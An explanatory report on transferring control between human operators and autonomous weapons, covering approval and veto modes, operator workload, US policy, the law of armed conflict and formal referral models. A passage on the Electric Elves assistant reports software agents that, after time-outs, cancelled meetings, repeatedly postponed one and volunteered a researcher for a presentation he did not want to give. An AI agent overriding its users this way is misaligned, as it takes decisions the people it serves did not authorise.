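# Handing control between people and autonomous weapons: keeping accountability checks without overloading the operator

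## What happens when control of a weapon changes hands

Under the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no further action by an operator. States have not agreed on a definition in any international forum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the American one may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the White House ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, to be ready within 90 days. No new text appears to be public yet.

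The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines the term in nearly the same way. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that whoever switches the weapon on does not know which target it will attack, or exactly when and where, because the weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. A weapon can work this way without complex software, and most of the existing systems that the ICRC describes run on fairly simple rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting in 2017, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition. Air-defence batteries that shoot down incoming missiles are a typical example.

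### Approval, veto and the meaning of silence

A person still supervises most of these weapons, in one of two ways. In approval mode the weapon acts only after a person approves, while in veto mode it acts unless a person stops it in time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call these "management by consent" and "management by exception". Their example of a weapon with both modes is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system whose operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch in veto mode.

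If the operator does not respond because they are distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming, the weapon cannot fire in approval mode but can in veto mode.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "human on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets while an operator can still intervene. The same hardware can fit either category. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon that can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. A transfer of control may therefore involve only a change of setting.

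### Three directions

A transfer of control passes authority over a decision from a machine to a person, from a person to a machine, or from one person to another.

In a referral, the machine passes one case to a person to decide. This is the kind of transfer most people picture, and usually the one with a time limit.

Authority passes from people to the weapon when an operator switches a battery to veto mode because too many missiles are coming in at once, or when a commander grants a standing authorisation, which permits actions in advance within stated limits of target, place and time. People then have to do their checking before anybody knows what the weapon will find.

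Control passes from one person to another at every shift change and whenever an operator refers a doubtful case to a commander. The controls and display stay the same, but anything the outgoing operator had worked out about a contact and not written down is lost to the person taking over.

A transfer of control can cover only some of a weapon's functions. The ICRC distinguishes direct, shared and supervisory control. Under direct control, a person operates every function. Under shared control, as with many armed drones, a crew handles the targeting while software does the flying. Under supervisory control, the machine operates on its own while a person watches and can step in. A referral returns a single decision to a person while the machine continues its other functions.

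### Thirty seconds in a command post

In an invented case, an operator sits in the command post of a battery that protects an air base. The battery has a standing authorisation to shoot down missiles inside a defended sector, but it needs the operator's approval to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. A fast, descending track appears on the radar, with no reply from a transponder (the device aircraft use to identify themselves). The classification software cannot determine whether it is a cruise missile or an aircraft in trouble. At 250 metres a second, it will cover 7.5 kilometres in the next 30 seconds and then be too close for an interceptor to stop.

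Here, the weapon stops acting alone when its classification score falls below the threshold for automatic fire. The Department of Defense requires a trigger of this general kind. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the score threshold is too lax, the operator never sees the doubtful cases, but if it is too strict, doubtful cases take up most of the operator's attention.

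The request then appears as an alarm and a window on the screen. The operator may be dealing with another track or writing up the last one. They have to notice the alarm, recognize that it requires a decision and not just attention, and find the deadline.

The briefing is the evidence that comes with the request: where the track began, its height and speed, the civilian flight corridors nearby, and the reason for the referral. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for human-robot teams, taken from 14 standards, reports and papers. It separates information that keeps a person aware of the situation from information that steers a choice, such as a recommendation or an alert. A plot of the track's path is the first kind and a flashing "engage" is the second. An operator with 30 seconds may well read the flashing word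 and skip the plot.

The operator then checks whether the path fits an aircraft trying to land and whether the track is real. Patriot radars working close to one another have shown false targets, which Cummings and colleagues call "ghosting". The obvious way to rule one out is to radio the neighboring battery and ask what its radar shows.

The operator's acceptance of authority is easy to overlook. Both the operator and the software have to register the moment when the decision becomes the operator's. Otherwise the operator may think the machine is still handling the track after the software has stopped, or the machine may fire while the operator is still on the radio. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, allows a person to gain control through either a coordinated handoff that both sides agree to or an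 override that doesn't need the machine's agreement. Once the person is in charge, control returns to the machine only by mutual agreement. In the command post, a "take" button that freezes automatic fire on this one track would be enough to register the operator's acceptance.

When the operator makes a decision, the system records it. The record should include what the screen showed and when, who was logged in, and what that person pressed, because the word "approved" alone is not much help to an investigator.

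The system also needs a fallback for when no one answers. A self-driving car whose driver does not respond can pull over and stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites an international standard under which a person must then interact with the system before the car resumes. Stopping is not always safe even for cars, and the ICRC gives the example of a sudden halt on a busy highway. The air-defence battery has no equivalent of pulling over. If it holds fire, a missile may hit the base, and if it fires, it may kill the crew of a damaged aircraft. Somebody has to choose between those defaults beforehand, in calm conditions, and that choice is itself a decision about the use of force.

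Suppose 30 seconds are available from the moment the alarm sounds. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice it, 8 to read the briefing and 4 to decide and press, and the command needs 3 to reach the launcher and take effect. That leaves twelve seconds for checking. A ten-second radio call to the next battery reduces this to two. If the software also requires a typed reason before it accepts the answer, the operator runs out of time. These figures are invented, but time is limited in any real system, and each check uses some of it.

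### What the checks confirm

Governance verification here means the checks and records that show a use of force was authorised, lawful on the facts known, and decided by an identified person. It has four parts that can fail separately.

One check is whether the person at the console has authority to control the weapon. This should be the person on the duty list, with a permission that is still in force, and not a colleague using someone else's login or an intruder on the network. Another check is whether the attack stays within its authorised limits of place, time and kind of target. Software can compare a position with a map and a time with a deadline much faster than any operator can.

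Judging whether the target is what it seems is harder. The evidence is incomplete, an enemy may have tampered with it, and the software has referred the case because its own identification was not good enough. Extra seconds of human attention probably help most here. Whether the shot is within authorised limits can also depend on this judgement. The battery's standing authorisation covers missiles, so somebody must decide what the track is before anyone can tell whether the shot is covered.

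Last, a record has to survive an attack. A log kept only in the command post is lost if a missile hits the post, and one that depends on a radio link has gaps whenever the enemy jams the link.

An attack can pass on three of these counts and still be a disaster, as when the right operator, acting inside the right sector and leaving a perfect log, shoots down a friendly aircraft. Law and military policy determine how much checking each item needs, but if a protocol lumps them together as "human verification", it is impossible to tell which of them the operator spent time checking.

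### Load, and how to measure it

Task load is the number of tasks an operator gets in a fixed time, such as four referrals in ten minutes, and can be counted directly. Cognitive load is the demand those tasks make on the operator's limited attention and working memory. It depends on the person and the time of day as well as the tasks. Four referrals may be routine for a rested specialist but too much for a recruit at the end of a night shift. In an experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Their performance fell markedly at 16, whether events came slowly or quickly. The researchers could count the missiles to measure task load, but had to infer cognitive load from the operators' performance.

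Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can have the lower of these three levels without the higher. In the command post, the lowest level is seeing the track. The next is understanding that a descending aircraft without a transponder may have lost its electrical power, and the highest is expecting such an aircraft to turn towards the runway within the next few seconds. An operator who takes over from a machine that had been handling everything starts at the lowest level, with some of the time to decide already gone.

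Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they estimate it in several ways. The most common tool is a questionnaire from the 1980s, the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. The score, usually from 0 to 100, is the average of the six ratings, sometimes weighted by how much each one mattered to the person. It measures how loaded people felt rather than the load of the task itself, and it relies on their memory, which has already smoothed out the highs and lows.

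A low workload score is weak evidence that an operator is checking plans carefully. In a small civilian pilot reported in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), people gave robots plain-language instructions for taking apart electric-car batteries and approved each plan before the robots moved. Their NASA-TLX workload scores were very low, with a mean of 14.95 and a median of 9.67. But the average time to action was 198 seconds, and the pilot covered only 14 instructions and had no second interface for comparison. The bigger problem is that people would report a low workload whether a good display made careful approval easy or they pressed "go" without reading, which takes hardly any effort.

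A second task gives a less subjective measure. The experimenter asks the operator to do the main job and also press a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed presses suggest that the main job is using up the operator's spare capacity. But the extra task adds to the operator's load, which makes it a poor fit for live operations. Eye and heart measures avoid adding load. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort and the small variations between heartbeats tend to shrink, but pupils also react to light, and hearts to fear and exertion. Cummings and colleagues, writing in the 2000s, found such signals too noisy, and too different from one person to the next, for operational use.

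Experimenters test situation awareness separately, by asking operators about the state of the simulated battle. Researchers still dispute whether the questions disrupt the work, and whether people who expect them start to watch the screen differently. All these instruments measure judgement only indirectly, because an operator with a manageable workload and good awareness of the situation can still approve a case without properly checking it.

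### Too little to do

Less work does not always improve attention. People tend to perform worst when they have far too much to do or almost nothing, a pattern that textbooks draw as an upside-down U named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. Their 1908 experiments were on mice learning under electric shock, so the curve is better treated as a rough guide to human workload than as a law. There is separate evidence that having too little to do hurts performance. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps, and they began to miss more of them after about half an hour.

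Changing control is difficult in air defence because crews may watch an empty sky for hours and then have seconds to act. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations in general as long inactive stretches followed by bursts of activity, when the operator must reorient just as performance matters most. Giving the machine all the routine work reduces the operator's average workload, but it may also mean that the operator sees only the hard cases, and gets no warning before they arrive.

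### The tension

Removing checks saves seconds but weakens accountability. If nobody confirms the target and nobody is recorded as making the decision, an inquiry may be unable to establish who was responsible, or whether the attack was lawful given what people knew at the time.

Past some point, adding checks leads the operator to stop weighing any of them and to complete them only because the software will not proceed otherwise. People already tend to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). The ICRC also warns of a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for the outcome on to the machine. The problem is hard to catch because five confirmations leave a fuller log than one, whether or not the operator thought about them.

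Giving the operator more time would ease the conflict. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene or authorise before an attack begins. Designers can build that delay into a weapon that searches for targets, but in the command post the time available depends on the incoming track, and designers can extend it only slightly.

There is little evidence that anyone has solved this problem. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface", and give 2029–2030 as the date for testing override and abort controls with real operators. No test of a public, in-service protocol seems to have checked both whether its records would let an outsider establish who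 decided and on what grounds, and whether its operators were still exercising judgement when they gave approval. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

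## What laws and military policies require to be verified

Designers of a handover protocol cannot drop every check that takes too long, because the law requires some checks and standing orders require others. Laws and policies are good evidence of what a protocol must contain, but much weaker evidence of whether an operator can complete every check in 30 seconds, because they rarely include times, workloads or a standard of performance.

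### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a working paper submitted to UN talks in August 2018, the US government described the word as deliberately flexible, because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service takes the phrase to cover broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so judgement does not require a person at the controls. On that reading, a commander who studies a sector, sets its limits and switches on a battery has already exercised judgement, even if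 nobody looks at the individual tracks.

Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Both descriptions fit, because the directive imposes many procedural requirements on the people who build and buy a weapon but sets no minimum level of human involvement when the weapon fires.

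The clause most relevant to transfers of control requires a weapon to break off, or seek operator input "before continuing the engagement", when it cannot keep to its limits. Read strictly, this means the weapon holds fire if the operator does not answer. In the command post, the battery would let the doubtful track through. But the test is what the commander and operator intended, so a commander could write into the standing authorisation that the battery fires at tracks on a certain course if the operator does not answer. The clause also does not prevent confident mistakes. If the software scores an airliner as a near-certain cruise missile, it detects no conflict with the operator's intentions and does not refer the decision to the operator.

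The directive's rules on displays matter most for the handover itself. A display must clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules cover the step at which the operator accepts authority, but the directive doesn't specify how much evidence the display should show or for how long.

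The policy also has few requirements for records. Technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which implies some kind of log, but no clause requires the weapon to record who approved a shot or what that person had seen. A manufacturer could probably satisfy the auditing rule with engineering data alone.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon, its displays and its training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to a test of the operator, and it specifies no method or pass mark. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs the review, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by delivering the weapon in approval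 mode.

Air defence is largely exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are materiel. The battery in the command post would probably qualify, though a crewed aircraft is hard to class as "materiel". The ordinary rules on testing, training and displays still apply, but senior officials look less closely at the weapons that give their operators the least time to act. This is arguably justified, because these weapons mostly shoot at objects and armed forces have decades of experience with them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

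The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers target-finding software inside a weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers separate software that draws up target lists for a headquarters. CSIS argues for treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, an operator's briefing could come from a program that never went through the directive's tests. A 2026 study found that US software acquisition rules cover human oversight only partly, so they fill only part of this gap.

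### The 2026 revision and the Senate's text

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for the update. No reliable public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. The Pentagon may have revised it without announcing it, though an earlier defence act requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

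The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a new version might stress the same things. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Veto mode could meet that definition, and perhaps so could a correction made after a bad strike. The new version must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment".

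A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports similar worries among congressional Democrats, prompted partly by the military's recent use of AI in large operations. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive, which CSIS describes as its first fixed revision cycle. The checks a protocol must include could therefore change several times during a weapon's service life.

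Congress may write some of these requirements into statute. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which includes rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put the directive's review process and its "appropriate levels" phrase into law, and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, attribute a similarly worded provision to Senator Mark Kelly.

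"Ultimate human responsibility" is no easier to test than "appropriate levels", but the committee went on to list what a weapon must provide:

- supervision by human operators
- a means of intervening or ending the engagement
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of target-selection data and logic

The record-keeping duty goes further than the directive. An investigator could use such records to reconstruct why the machine picked a target, but the records would not necessarily show what the operator saw or why the operator agreed. Investigators need that information just as much to determine who was responsible.

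The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near-miss records would be especially useful to anyone designing a handover, because when an operator catches a wrong identification at the last second, there is no accident to investigate. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of these weapons, and its only categorical ban covers decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

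A committee has approved these rules, but they are not yet law. The Institute for Law & AI describes negotiations over the 2027 bill as under way, and the final bill may change the rules or leave them out.

Suppliers have also tried to set limits. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A limit that exists only in a supplier's contract is a weak basis for a protocol, because the customer can press the supplier to remove it or buy elsewhere.

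### Precautions in attack

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of any change to the Pentagon's directive. The law's most detailed list of checks is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The treaty's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so launching an interceptor can count as an attack.

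Article 57 places most of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (the rule of proportionality). Attackers must give civilians effective advance warning where circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

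"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A battery commander with 30 seconds is therefore required to check less than a planner with a week. For operations at sea and in the air, the treaty uses a slightly looser phrase, "all reasonable precautions". The treaty does not specify a time for checking under either standard.

Much of this work can be done before launch. A planner can choose the weapon, estimate the harm around a fixed bunker and warn the neighbourhood days ahead. Verification is harder to do early because the facts can change before the strike. A truck that carried ammunition at noon may carry a family at three o'clock, and a soldier who was fighting may have surrendered. The duty to cancel depends on facts that emerge after the decision to attack. Planners can build in a way to stop the attack, but a person or system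 still has to watch for those changes.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these legal judgements. The duty depends on facts becoming "apparent", but the article does not specify to whom. The ICRC holds that people must make the judgements and cannot transfer them to a machine. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* agrees that the duties bind persons and not weapons, but it is more permissive because it does not require the weapon to make any legal judgement, as long as the person using it complies with the law. Neither position requires a person to watch every shot, but on the ICRC's view the person has to decide close enough to the attack, in time and place, for the judgement still to fit the facts.

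The number of assessments required depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander releases a weapon for two hours over 20 square kilometres and it destroys nine vehicles. That could be one attack, which the commander assessed once, or nine attacks that each needed an assessment. Article 57 does not specify which. The more broadly an attack is defined, the more of the checking happens during planning, when there is plenty of time but less information.

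Protocol I also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Under the Pentagon's manual, as revised in 2023, attackers must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates a military objective. A referral usually means the identification is uncertain, so this presumption favours holding fire when no answer comes, at least where the target might be civilian. It helps less with the track over the air base, where the evidence for a missile is substantial and a wrong guess either way may kill people.

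### The UN talks

States have discussed specific rules for these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts is working on a draft, which its chair revises as the talks go on, that contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise that combines "judgement", the term the United States uses, with "control", the term the ICRC and many other governments use, while "context-appropriate" allows the amount required to vary.

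The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares several national and allied wordings. One British document requires "appropriate human oversight", while another refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. It is hard to see what an operator would do differently under each of these phrases.

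In September 2025, 42 states told the experts that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to start negotiations. The United States and Russia, among others, blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

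The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law governs autonomous technologies. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

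The draft phrase is not currently binding, but it shows roughly what a broad group of governments can accept. Any protocol built today may still be in use when the experts finish their work.

### How close to the attack a person must decide

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, sets one of the strictest standards. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Sharkey ranks human control in five levels:

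1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey rejects approval mode (level 3) because of automation bias, and veto mode (level 4) because the operator has only a short time to find a reason to stop the attack. Even level 1 is adequate only if the operator knows the situation in the target area at the time of the specific attack, thinks actively about it, has enough time to consider the target and the likely incidental harm, and can stop the attack quickly. Level 2 can be acceptable under the same conditions.

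In its 2019 treaty proposals, Stop Killer Robots similarly calls for an operator who understands the surroundings and the weapon, and who has enough time to deliberate. The coalition also wants an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The referral in the command post fails Sharkey's standard because the software has already picked out the track and the operator has about twelve seconds to check it. The criticism is fair for many approval screens, but the standard is hardest to apply in air defence, because forbidding a hurried answer leaves the base with either no defence or an automatic one.

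In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini keep a version of Sharkey's scale but let the required level of human control depend on the weapon, its mission and its surroundings. They give the controller three roles: a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, someone who can answer for the outcome, and a moral agent who makes the decisions about other people's lives. The stricter levels apply by default, and states would agree on exceptions. For example, a supervised veto might be enough for a defensive weapon that shoots down incoming munitions.

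This suits the command post better. The operator could supervise missile interceptions in veto mode and make a fuller decision about anything that might have a crew. But someone has to classify a target before the operator knows which rule applies, and the battery refers tracks to the operator because that classification has failed. A protocol on this model needs a rule for unidentified objects as well as one for each known type.

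SIPRI and the ICRC concentrate on practical measures. In their joint report *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues group these into three kinds:

- **Limits on the weapon's use:** the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may operate, and a mechanism that shuts it down.
- **Control of the environment:** barriers, exclusion zones and warnings that keep civilians away.
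- **Human-machine interaction:** supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

Commanders can combine these and, to some extent, use more of one to make up for less of another. A battery that fires only over a closed stretch of sea demands less of its operator than one beneath an airline route. This is the most helpful of the proposals for an overloaded operator, because most of the work on limits and surroundings happens before the weapon is active. But a fishing boat can enter a closed area after the commander has checked it, and then only the supervisor or the weapon's own sensors can protect the boat.

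In the US position, the people who design and test the weapon, the commanders who write its orders and the operators who choose to activate it all exercise human judgement. The US argues that the machine should carry out what those people intended, and that manual control is not always the best way to achieve this. A well-tested interceptor may well be more accurate than a tired operator with two seconds left to act. Some writers call a related idea "meaningful human command". However, designers and commanders cannot assess a specific situation that arises after they have done their work, such as a damaged aircraft descending without a transponder. Testing can show how often the software misreads aircraft of that kind, but somebody still has to decide what to do about that particular aircraft.

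### When each duty can be carried out

The table combines treaty law, American policy and a committee draft, which do not have the same force. "Protocol I" means Additional Protocol I, "the directive" means Directive 3000.09, and the Senate entries are proposals. The timings are interpretations, since few of the rules specify when a check must happen. Preparation and software can handle much of the checking. The duties that demand the most from the operator in the final seconds are verifying a target that can move or change, reassessing civilian harm when the facts change, answering a referral and stopping an attack.

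| Duty | Source | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review whether the weapon is lawful | Protocol I; the directive | Yes | No | Repeat if the weapon changes |
| Test the weapon, its displays and its operators' training | The directive | Yes | No | Repeat if software or conditions change |
| Set limits on target, place and time | The directive; SIPRI and ICRC measures | Yes | Software can enforce them | Compare the log with the limits |
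| Choose the weapon and method that minimise civilian harm | Protocol I | Yes | Sometimes, if there is an alternative | No |
| Verify that the target is military | Protocol I | Mostly, for a fixed target | Yes, for a target that can move or change | Too late to prevent harm |
| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Protocol I | Yes, on expected conditions | Again, if conditions change | An inquiry can judge the decision on the facts known then |
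| Warn civilians | Protocol I | Yes, where circumstances permit | Rarely | No |
| Get operator input or end the engagement | The directive | Set the trigger and the fallback | Yes | Check whether the trigger worked |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | Protocol I | Build in the means | Yes | No |
| Show who must act and what the system is doing | The directive | Design and test the display | Yes | No |
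| Record target-selection data and logic | Senate draft | Set up the log | Yes, automatically | Preserve and examine it |
| Log failures and near misses | Senate draft | Set up the repository | Software can flag them | Yes |

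## Formal models of when a machine should ask a person

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or get operator input when it cannot keep to its limits. It does not specify how many cases an operator can handle at once, or how long the weapon should wait for an answer. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control engineering have treated both as problems of expected cost. Their models help show which quantities matter and the direction of each one's effect. They are much weaker evidence of how a crew would behave in combat, because their numbers come from simulations, offices and short laboratory sessions.

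### Planning for a person who does not answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) replaced the single handover with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a sequence of steps planned in advance. In an A step, the software agent makes the decision. In an H step, it passes the decision to a human. A D step gains time by changing what other people expect, though this has a downside. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the person, postpones the deadline if no answer comes, and decides alone if there is still no answer.

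The idea came from a failure in Electric Elves, an office assistant the researchers had built for their own group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Its hardest job was deciding whether its user would get to a meeting on time. In the first version, Friday learned from past choices when to ask the user, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer. When a user never replied, colleagues were left sitting in the meeting room.

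The researchers then added a five-minute time-out, after which the Friday agent acted alone. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another reached its time-out and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and a fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give. The time-out ended the waiting, but it also let the agent decide in cases where it had asked because its own judgement was poor.

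The expected utility of asking a person, waiting until time T and then letting the agent decide is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [q(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [a(T) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, q(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by T, and a(T) is the expected quality of the agent's own decision. The first term covers answers that arrive by T, and the second covers the case where none does. A D step subtracts a penalty of its own and moves W back to an earlier point, where the loss is smaller.

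If the agent never takes the decision back, only the final deadline limits the loss from waiting. Scerri and colleagues show that the agent should take over once the expected loss from more waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they calculated a utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked first and then decided, and −277 if it asked and waited forever. With the user out of the department, waiting forever scored about −60 million. That absurd figure results from assuming that losses from waiting grow exponentially, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

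Waiting indefinitely can be right when the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and an answer is as likely in the next minute as it was in the last. In the air defence command post, by contrast, waiting does almost no harm for most of the 30 seconds and then a great deal, because the interceptor can no longer reach the track. The formula therefore puts T just before the last moment at which the fallback can still take effect. The quality of the fallback, a(T), also matters a lot, because the system uses it whenever the operator doesn't answer.

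A D step gives the person more time to answer. It helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time is unnecessary if the person is about to reply and useless if they never will. An air-defense battery cannot delay an incoming missile, but a drone circling over a road can often go round again while it waits.

No single strategy was best in every case. When the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. The revised Friday therefore chose a strategy for each meeting using a Markov decision process, a standard method for picking the best action in each situation based on how likely each outcome is.

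Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters happened again and that most of the remaining mistakes involved asking a few minutes too soon. Users also adapted, with some arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late. This is decent evidence that a planned sequence works better than a fixed time-out, although nobody ran the two versions side by side and the designers were among the users. It is weak evidence for weapons, because the person answering has only seconds and a wrong decision cannot be undone.

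### Which cases are worth an operator's time

An operator who always answers can still have too many cases. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out which cases software should refer to the operator. The work had funding from the Canadian Department of National Defence. In their model, software examines a batch of radar contacts, each of which is either hostile or not. It decides some of them itself and refers the rest to an operator, who examines each one afresh and makes the final decision. The operator becomes less accurate as the number of referred cases, the task load, increases.

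The rule starts from the penalties for mistakes. In the experiment, calling a harmless contact hostile (a false alarm) carried a penalty of 8, calling a hostile contact harmless (a miss) carried a penalty of 12, and a correct answer carried none. If the software gives a contact a probability p of being hostile, calling it harmless has an expected penalty of 12p, and calling it hostile has an expected penalty of 8(1 − p). The software chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. Its own decision is worth least at p = 0.4, where both options have an expected penalty of 4.8, because at any other p one of them has a lower expected penalty.

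If the operator decides instead, the expected cost at task load w is:

8(1 − p) × F(w) + 12p × [1 − H(w)]

F(w) is the operator's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless contacts they call hostile, and H(w) is the hit rate, the share of hostile contacts they call hostile. The model can add a fixed penalty for each interruption, but Kaza and colleagues set it to zero in the experiment. The "referral index" is the software's expected loss minus the operator's, which gives the expected reduction in loss from passing that case to a person.

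For a fixed task load, the best choice is to refer the cases with the highest indices to the operator. The total loss for the batch equals the loss if the software decided every case, minus the sum of the indices of the referred cases. The first term is fixed, so the total is lowest when the sum is highest. The software repeats this calculation for every permitted task load and chooses the one with the lowest total loss. It has to recalculate the indices each time because each additional referral lowers the operator's accuracy on all the referred cases.

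In an earlier version, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2021), in *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, proved that the software should refer the contacts whose chance of being hostile is closest to 50% if both kinds of error are equally serious, hostile and harmless contacts are equally common, and the operator weighs evidence perfectly. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the most valuable contacts to refer shift towards those with a lower chance of being hostile.

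With the fixed score threshold in the command post, a battery refers every doubtful track to the operator, whether there are three or thirty. Under the referral rule, a track that would be referred on a quiet night may not be referred during a raid. That is a sensible way to limit errors, but it leaves more decisions to the machine at the busiest times.

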